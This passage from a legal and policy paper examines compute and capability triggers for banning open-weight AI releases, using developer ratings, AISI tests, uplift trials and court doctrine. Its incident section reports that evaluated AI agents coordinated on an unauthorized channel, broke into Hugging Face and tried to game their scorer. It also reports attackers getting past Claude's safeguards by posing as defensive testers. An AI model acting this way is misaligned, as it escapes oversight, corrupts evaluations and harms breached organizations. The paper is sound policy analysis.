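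OpenAI made similar decisions that summer. It rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High for biology in July, and gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in August. The tests were mostly written questions about biological threats and laboratory problems. Both times OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the rating was a precaution.

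In the same week as the GPT-5 rating, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b after deciding that even a version trained for malicious use was below High. A High rating meant extra safeguards for GPT-5 but would have stopped the release of gpt-oss, so a skeptic might suspect that OpenAI rated gpt-oss lower in order to release it. The test results offer another explanation, since the modified gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had not rated High either.

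Nine months after the Opus 4 decision, further testing had still left Anthropic's models in what Anthropic (2026) called a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, developers have released stronger models. The company admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other developers or governments to act.

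### Anthropic's higher biology threshold in 2026

By mid-2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, and the harder decisions concerned CB-2.

The first of these came on June 9, with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company judged that the underlying model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

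Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had rewritten the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic (2026) says the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". Under a threshold that the company adopted in March 2025, the condition was that a model could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. An assessor using that wording might well have decided that Mythos 5 met that condition. Under the 2026 wording, the model must be able to replace rare experts, which is a harder condition to meet.

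These documents do not show that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular result, and the new version is more precise. But Anthropic made another change close to a launch. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect eight days before the company launched Opus 4 and removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. A law that referred to developers' own thresholds would let the companies it regulates change its scope.

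Later decisions relied heavily on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and the company based its rating on these similarities because it thought the weaknesses limited the model's ability to stand in for a scarce expert. If the uncertain judgment about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the one about Opus 5.5 is probably wrong too.

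In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the rating but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Comparing a model with the previous one works well while models improve gradually, but would fail at a jump.

Anthropic handled doubt differently at its two thresholds. It treated Opus 4 as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule out the capability. It was also unsure about Mythos 5 and 5.1, but placed them below the threshold. The company could reply that it had found specific weaknesses in the later models, which gives its decision some support. Still, an outsider could not have predicted from the policy how much doubt would lead Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed.

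The higher rating would also have changed less in practice than it would under a ban on publishing weights above CB-2. The policy calls for protections above CB-2 that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider range of uses, and Anthropic had already given Opus 5.5 expanded biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use the safeguarded Fable, while organizations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Under a ban, the same uncertain judgment would decide whether a developer could publish at all.

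### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7 after a few days of tests, announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached that level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

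OpenAI started with ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used many fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

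Experts then directed Astra at a browser and an operating system with strong protections. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This might not meet a strict reading of OpenAI's own definition. One way to reach Critical is to develop attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI's summary in the same announcement describes it working without a person "guiding each step". A model that needs an expert to choose the target and check on progress might meet the summary but not the definition.

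Outside testing supports both readings. Irregular, the security company that also worked with AISI on token budgets, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" category. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An assessor who required proof that Astra met every part of the definition might have kept it at High. OpenAI weighed the evidence as a whole, which seems sensible because one working attack on a popular browser could do more damage than attacks on a dozen obscure programs.

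The Critical rating delayed Astra's release, but OpenAI released the model after deciding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. In tests with prompts written to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone with the weights could train those refusals away.

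### AISI's test on a hardened network

Three months after the rating, AISI published evidence from its own test. After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI had built a series of harder simulated networks, consulting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the designs. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company network with stronger security controls. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted attack route, so a model had to discover its own.

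AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Both Astra models did original security research during their runs. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

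Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of how the model performs on this network. If the runs were independent, its true success rate there is above 73% with 95% confidence. The runs are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on other companies' networks, because they all had the same target.

The attack was also easier than a real one because there were no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access. Sol was only one generation older, so its failures suggest that the network was still difficult.

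AISI considers that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. It fits the other way a model can reach that level, which is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. The target counts as hardened, at least compared with The Last Ones, because it had stronger controls, and the attack counts as novel because there was no planted route. The definition also requires an "end-to-end" attack. An assessor could object that getting into a network is often the hardest part, and that the setup error may have helped the model get in. Another could reply that criminals regularly buy stolen passwords, so a model that starts with some access is a realistic threat.

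AISI did not decide whether either model could be released. OpenAI had written the threshold, applied it and released GPT-6 Astra before AISI published anything. The official response was to advise potential victims. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

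### "Cannot rule out" compared with positive proof

Developers and government institutes use two rules to handle doubt about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a model counts as dangerous unless the tests show that it is not, while a positive-proof rule requires the tests to show that it is. The choice of rule matters most when many results are unclear.

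In the earlier invented group of 100 models, 10 are hazardous. A set of tests might correctly clear 80 harmless models and identify 5 hazardous ones, but give unclear results for the remaining 10 harmless and 5 hazardous models.

| | Positive proof | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 5 | 20 |
| Hazardous models missed | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless models covered | 0 | 10 |

A rule that requires proof that a model is hazardous is underinclusive, because it misses half the hazardous models. If the rule instead covers every model that might be hazardous, it becomes overinclusive, since half of the models it restricts are harmless.

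The overinclusion gets worse as models become too capable for the existing tests. Anthropic's models came to pass nearly every quick biology test, so the company could no longer use those tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. If that happened with another 30 harmless models in the example, the "cannot rule out" rule would cover 50 models, 40 of them harmless, while the positive-proof rule would still cover 5. A government that chose the "cannot rule out" rule would therefore need to keep paying for harder tests, or the rule would eventually restrict almost every capable model.

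Developers have tried to control the amount of precaution with a safety margin. Early versions of Anthropic's policy had a sixfold buffer, intended to keep a model from reaching a threshold before the next round of tests. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds for a similar purpose. A legislature that wrote a margin into law would have the same difficulty justifying its size, and the law would be overinclusive because it would cover every model between the alert level and the real threshold.

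Precaution makes more sense for published weights, because nobody can recall them, but it is also more burdensome when it results in a ban. When evaluations were inconclusive, Anthropic and OpenAI added classifiers and kept selling their models. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Under a ban, the developer of an open-weight model would lose the whole release. The precautionary ratings of 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak support for a ban based on the same kind of doubt.

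A law could let the government hold back a doubtful model for a fixed period, then require positive proof to hold it any longer. OpenAI took 25 days to move Astra from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating, so a hold of two or three months might be long enough for cyberattacks. In biology, Anthropic was still unsure nine months after it released Opus 4. The government would often have to allow the release of such a model if the hold were short, but a long hold could keep harmless models off the internet until they were obsolete.

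### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. Both must approve the assessment in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks. The policy requires outside review when a model can automate AI research and the company has removed important details from the public version of the assessment. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself trigger outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI, notes that the company's risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

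Developers can gain from rating a model's capabilities either low or high. A low rating helps them avoid expense, delay and safeguards that annoy customers. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, for example, it was still trying to reduce the number of harmless requests that its classifiers blocked. A high rating advertises a powerful model, and a company that sells access through its own servers might welcome a law that stops rivals from giving similar models away. But a developer that wants to publish its weights has an incentive only to rate its model low. The cautious ratings that closed developers have given their own models are therefore a poor guide to how others would behave under a release ban.

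AISI's result is more useful to a court than OpenAI's own because a government institute does not sell models. But AISI still depends on the companies, since only OpenAI could provide the Astra models with their safeguards switched off. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. Governments also have their own interests, and the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that officials can restrict a model without publishing a standard.

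Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to private information verify developers' claims. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the companies, companies could not shop for a favorable auditor, and people moving between auditors and companies would face a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones a company has picked. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would let developers pay their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want to replace that arrangement with one that makes auditors less dependent on the companies they assess.

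## Trials with human participants and recorded incidents

Researchers have begun to run randomized trials to measure how many more people could carry out an attack with an AI model's help. In these trials, some people get AI models and others get only the internet. Test scores do not measure this effect, and even an independent auditor can only confirm the scores. Incidents in which people or AI agents did real damage are a second source of evidence.

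### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest biology trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teaching. They had to work out each procedure themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones.

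All 153 participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The three core tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

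| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Success at a typical task, estimated by pooling all five tasks | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

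The main result was no significant difference, but its interval is so wide that AI could have either cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The pooled estimate gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task and probably rules out an effect larger than 2.6-fold. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered.

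The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The observed rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

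The models in the trial are also old. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others of that generation, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year, so anyone can now download models that are generally stronger than these.

The result still surprised people who study the subject. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people for predictions beforehand. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, were the most accurate, though they also overestimated how much AI would help.

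The survey also measured how much such a trial would change forecasters' estimates of the danger to the public. Before the results, the median forecaster put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Afterward the figure fell to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without, the forecasters would put it at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their initial estimate of the risk. These are opinions about a rare event, but they suggest that even a laboratory trial is only indirect evidence of the harm a law would aim to prevent.

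### Test scores and written plans

Models look far more dangerous on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems that come up in virology experiments, often with images. Experts average 22.1%, while Anthropic reports 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 58% for the later Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to lessons from the trial written by one of the people who ran it and published by METR (2026).

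Novices can use some of that knowledge to give better answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, which put them above the expert average. Across all the tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

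AI made no clear difference on one long virology design task, in which all participants received the published paper describing the method. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped mainly with finding the paper. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may come from faster searching, which matters less when an attacker already knows where to look.

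Developers also test whether models help people write plans. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than a group with only the internet, though the internet-only group had just six members. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best plan had two critical failures.

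AISI's results were more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. AISI's fivefold figure concerns the quality of what people wrote, whereas the Cambridge trial measured whether they could finish a sequence of tasks, so the results don't flatly contradict each other.

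### Why the laboratory results are weaker

Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the Cambridge trial could easily have missed a real effect. But there are good reasons to expect a gap even in a much larger trial.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. The test requires no manual laboratory skill, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, heavier users did no better at the cell task, so more practice at prompting might not have solved the problem.

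Many laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups in the Cambridge trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating a dish.

The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials for the assembly task, mistakes that a novice could not catch. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the correct ones about as often. Anthropic saw a related pattern when it tested Mythos 5.1 with experts and non-experts. People who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

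Finally, a long procedure can fail at any step. A model that cuts the number of fatal errors in a plan from seven to four has improved it considerably, but the plan will still fail. If a later model removed the last few errors, success rates might jump even though its test scores had barely changed.

The laboratory setting could bias the result in either direction. Participants did not have to buy equipment, obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project, as a real attacker would. But they could work only during the sessions and had no specialized biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could recognize a bad answer. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, partly because success is harder to define for new research.

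A capability trigger set at the expert average on the virology test would have covered o3 in early 2025. Later that year, novices with access to o3 and other leading models were no more likely to complete the trial's core tasks than novices without access. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that such a trigger is overinclusive. The government could answer that the trial was too small to rule out that access doubled their chances, and that novices are not the only people it worries about. Both arguments are sound, and together they leave little support for using the expert average on the virology test as a measure of hazard.

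A legislature could require a human trial before each release instead of relying on written tests. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. Time is the bigger obstacle, since four people worked on the project for over a year and developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. A hold of two or three months would barely cover the eight weeks that participants spent in the laboratory.

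METR proposes running trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. It limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes published weights. A trial of those weights would have to come before publication, or the government would have to decide without its results.

### Trials of cyberattacks

A trial of the same kind in cybersecurity went out of date within months. AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to test 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which half the participants received AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and everyone was assigned three simulated attacks to carry out from beginning to end.

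The differences were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the benefit to novices came in the first steps. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI ran into at least one, and 40% of that half needed three or more further attempts. Someone using modified open weights would not have that problem, so the trial probably understates what the same models could do without safeguards.

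RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which work through a task on their own instead of advising a person. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

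By June 2026, AI gave more than a little help to unskilled attackers who could install Claude Code. A legislator who read only the first of the two RAND reports, published in May, less than a month before the second, might have concluded otherwise. The second report did not recruit new novices, but this was hardly necessary because the user no longer did much of the work. Open-weight models were close behind, since GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks.

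RAND's targets had no active defenses, and the researchers point out that AI may also strengthen defenders. Skill may still matter against harder targets. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, while weaker teams gained less. Teams chose whether to use AI, and the company that ran the contest published the results, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Still, it conflicts with the tentative evidence in RAND's first study that novices gain the most.

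Cybersecurity and biology therefore require different evidence. A cyberattacker can now have a model carry out the attack, but in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work, so a trial with human participants provides information that no test of the model can.

### Five incidents

On January 1, 2025, a soldier's rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers repeated information already on the internet and included warnings.

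In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on malware called LameHug, which queried an open-weight model from Alibaba to generate commands for infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group.

Anthropic disclosed two serious cases in 2025. In August it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some of more than $500,000. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work in the second case. The attackers had got the model to comply by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

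The attackers in the fifth incident were OpenAI's own AI agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. METR (2026) investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

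The table compares these cases with the two triggers. The compute figure for Alibaba's model combines Epoch AI's estimate for the base model with a calculation for the later training on code.

| Incident | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability rating at the time | Above a 10^26 line? | Covered by a capability trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | ChatGPT, version unclear | No confirmed figure | Below OpenAI's High level | Probably not | No |
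| LameHug malware, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open-weight) | About 4.6 × 10^24 | No known rating | No | Probably not |
| Data theft and extortion, August 2025 | Claude, version unclear | No confirmed figure | No cyber threshold; Opus 4 had extra protections because of biology | Unclear | Only by a biology trigger, if the model was Opus 4 |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Claude, version unclear | No confirmed figure | As above | Unclear | As above |
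| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI agents | No confirmed figure | OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical | Unclear | Not by one set at Critical; perhaps by a lower one |

Neither trigger does well, but the table is a poor basis for choosing between them. Outsiders do not know the model's training compute in four of the five cases. The developers also kept those four models' weights private, so a rule on publishing weights would not have applied. The Hugging Face break-in happened inside a company's own testing program, where a release rule has no effect.

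LameHug is the only case that involved open weights. Training the model took about a twentieth of the compute needed to reach a 10^26 threshold, so a challenger could call the threshold underinclusive. But the malware used the model only to generate simple commands that a competent hacker could write. A capability trigger meant to prevent catastrophes should exclude such a model. The Las Vegas case is similar because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave the man only information he could have found with a search engine.

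Five cases are also too few for a meaningful percentage, and they are not a random sample. Anthropic could discover the extortion and the espionage because the attackers were using its servers. Nobody monitors a model that a criminal has downloaded, so a shortage of reported harm from open weights is weak evidence that they are safe. Companies also have some control over what becomes public. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of events. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigators to get complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves.

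A list of incidents also omits harmless models, so it cannot show how many of them a trigger would restrict. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered Alibaba's model, along with hundreds of others that are not in the table.

An incident also depends on who uses the model and how well its safeguards work, so it does not measure the hazard of the weights alone. The spies succeeded partly because they were skilled and had found a story that got past Claude's safeguards, while other customers were using Claude for ordinary programming. If Anthropic had blocked the campaign on the first day, it would not appear in the table, but the model would have been just as capable.

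## How a court would weigh the record behind each trigger

No court has ruled on a ban on publishing weights, so this section applies the doctrine to a hypothetical statute. Suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish the weights of a covered model without a permit from the Commerce Department. The department may grant a permit if it finds publication "consistent with national security", and in practice it grants very few.

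The compute version of the statute covers any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the capability version covers any model that fails an evaluation of how much it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers remove the model's safeguards before the evaluation, and the government publishes the token budget and the pass mark.

A company applies for a permit, the department refuses, and the company sues. If the judges decide that weights are not speech, the government needs only a rational reason for the law and will almost certainly win. How closely the law fits its purpose matters if they decide or assume that the First Amendment applies. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. No precedent settles the case, so any claim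 about who would win is a prediction.

### Whether a capability test looks content-based

A court would first choose a level of scrutiny. The compute threshold looks content-neutral unless the court accepts Paradis's view that a limit on the size of a language model is a limit on speech itself. The capability trigger is harder to classify because a model can fail the evaluation by answering questions on a particular subject.

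Mark and Scher illustrate the distinction with public service announcements. A ban on showing cannabis in them is content-based, while a ban on broadcasting any of them after 10 p.m. is not. A written biology test resembles the cannabis ban because testers grade what the model writes about pathogens. The challenger could add that testing the model with its safeguards removed makes the problem worse. The developer then cannot pass by teaching the model to refuse, so it may have to leave virology papers out of the training data, and Barthold considers the selection of training data a protected editorial choice.

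The government would answer that it is regulating what people can do with the weights. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* supports this position by arguing that rules on tools for speaking deserve less stringent review than rules on speech. Mark and Scher contrast a weapons test with the refusal of DeepSeek's R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They call the refusal real censorship, but think that stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions is more like banning conduct.

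Two Supreme Court cases support different levels of scrutiny. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court held that a billboard rule was not content-based merely because an official had to read the sign to apply it. But that rule depended on where the advertised business was, regardless of what it sold, whereas a biology test depends on the subject. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court rejected the government's argument that a ban on supporting terrorist groups regulated only conduct. It applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny because the plaintiffs' conduct consisted of communicating a message.

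Cyber tests are easier to defend as content-neutral than written biology tests, because a program can check whether the model broke into a simulated network without anyone judging what the model wrote. A court might therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to the cyber tests and strict scrutiny to the biology tests. Congress could put the two rules in separate sections of the statute, so that the cyber rule would remain in force if a court struck down the biology rule.

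### The compute version under intermediate scrutiny

The challenger's best argument has four premises:

1. Some hazardous models fall below 10^26 FLOP, so the law does little to reduce the danger.
2. Some models above 10^26 FLOP are harmless, and restricting them does nothing for safety.
3. These harmless models account for a substantial portion of the law's burden.
4. Capability tests were available, and the government did not seriously consider relying on them.

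The government would probably have to accept the facts behind the first premise, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro appears to be such a model. But the law only has to make the public somewhat safer. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) offer some support here in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, arguing that the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to develop unexpected abilities that pose unique risks.

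The second premise is hard to dispute, because a FLOP count cannot distinguish a video generator from a model that finds software vulnerabilities. The government could argue that harmless models are a shrinking share of those above the threshold, since newer large models are generally more capable. Neither side has counted these models, but the government bears the burden of justifying the law.

On the fourth premise, the challenger could cite California's expert group and even Heim and Koessler, since neither would rely on compute alone. The government should be able to show that it studied capability tests and had reasons for not relying on them.

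The challenger's first premise is the weakest, because courts tolerate gaps under this test. The government has the most trouble answering the third. On today's evidence, the compute version of the rule would probably fail, mainly because nobody has measured how many harmless models it would restrict. Congress could improve the law's chances in court by having a government institute estimate that number before the law is passed.

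### The capability version under intermediate scrutiny

The challenger would argue that a high test score does not establish a real danger, that the pass mark may be in the wrong place, and that the law burdens every developer who wants to publish a model.

The first argument is much stronger for biology than for cyberattacks. The challenger can cite the Cambridge laboratory trial on biology, but models have carried out cyberattacks in simulation almost unaided. The government could reply that the trial was inconclusive and that courts let Congress interpret disputed evidence.

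The pass mark is unlikely to decide the case. Any pass mark will misclassify some models near it, and courts assessing narrow tailoring do not expect perfection. A government that publishes its test budget and explains why it chose its pass mark should be able to defend a reasonable one.

The burden of testing is a more serious problem. Someone who adapts a tiny open-weight model to sort emails would have to test it for cyber and biology capabilities before sharing it. The government could say that a short test is cheap, but its defense is weakest here because it would be requiring thousands of tests on models that plainly pose no danger. Exempting small models would solve most of the problem, though the government would then need a measure of size, such as compute.

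Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein considered a similar question in 2024 and concluded that California's SB 1047 was "sufficiently tailored". The version they discussed did not demand perfect safety. It let a developer certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had certain extremely hazardous capabilities. The bill restricted open release only for developers that could not certify this, because they had to take precautions that were probably impossible with open weights.

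They also described versions that might fail even intermediate scrutiny, such as a policy of rejecting every certification without reading it or deliberately setting an impossible standard. The compute version comes close to these, because a developer with a harmless large model has no reliable way to earn a permit. The capability version is closer to the bill they defended. They would accept it even if no current model could pass, just as a state may ban outdoor fires in a dry year even though the ban stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison works if the danger is as well established as that of wildfire, which is still disputed for biology.

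### When similar weights are already public

Suppose the company's model fails the evaluation, but anyone can already download an equally capable foreign model. The company would argue that the refusal protects nobody, since a criminal can use the foreign model instead. This argument threatens both versions of the statute, because a restriction must materially relieve the danger.

There is some precedent for considering prior publication. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal court stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. American export rules also exempt widely disseminated software, and the Harvard Law Review says this exemption codifies First Amendment values. But the exemption covers only software that is itself public, and the company wants to publish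 a different model with similar abilities.

Official documents on open weights would help the company too. It could cite the Commerce Department's finding in the AI Diffusion Rule, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". In its 2024 report, the NTIA considered marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do. Weil and colleagues would generally exempt open models and restrict them only if the government shows that they materially increase marginal risk, that milder rules are inadequate and that the restriction is narrowly tailored.

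The government's best reply is that a ban gives defenders time to prepare before a foreign company catches up. The government could also argue that two models with the same average score may have different strengths, or that the new one is much cheaper to run. And it could cite Wallace and colleagues' warning about small increases in danger that add up.

Those replies justify a delay better than a permanent ban. Once an equally capable model has been public for months, the weakest part of the government's case is the premise that refusing a permit still reduces the danger. American law cannot easily fix this weakness, because it does not control what companies publish abroad. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

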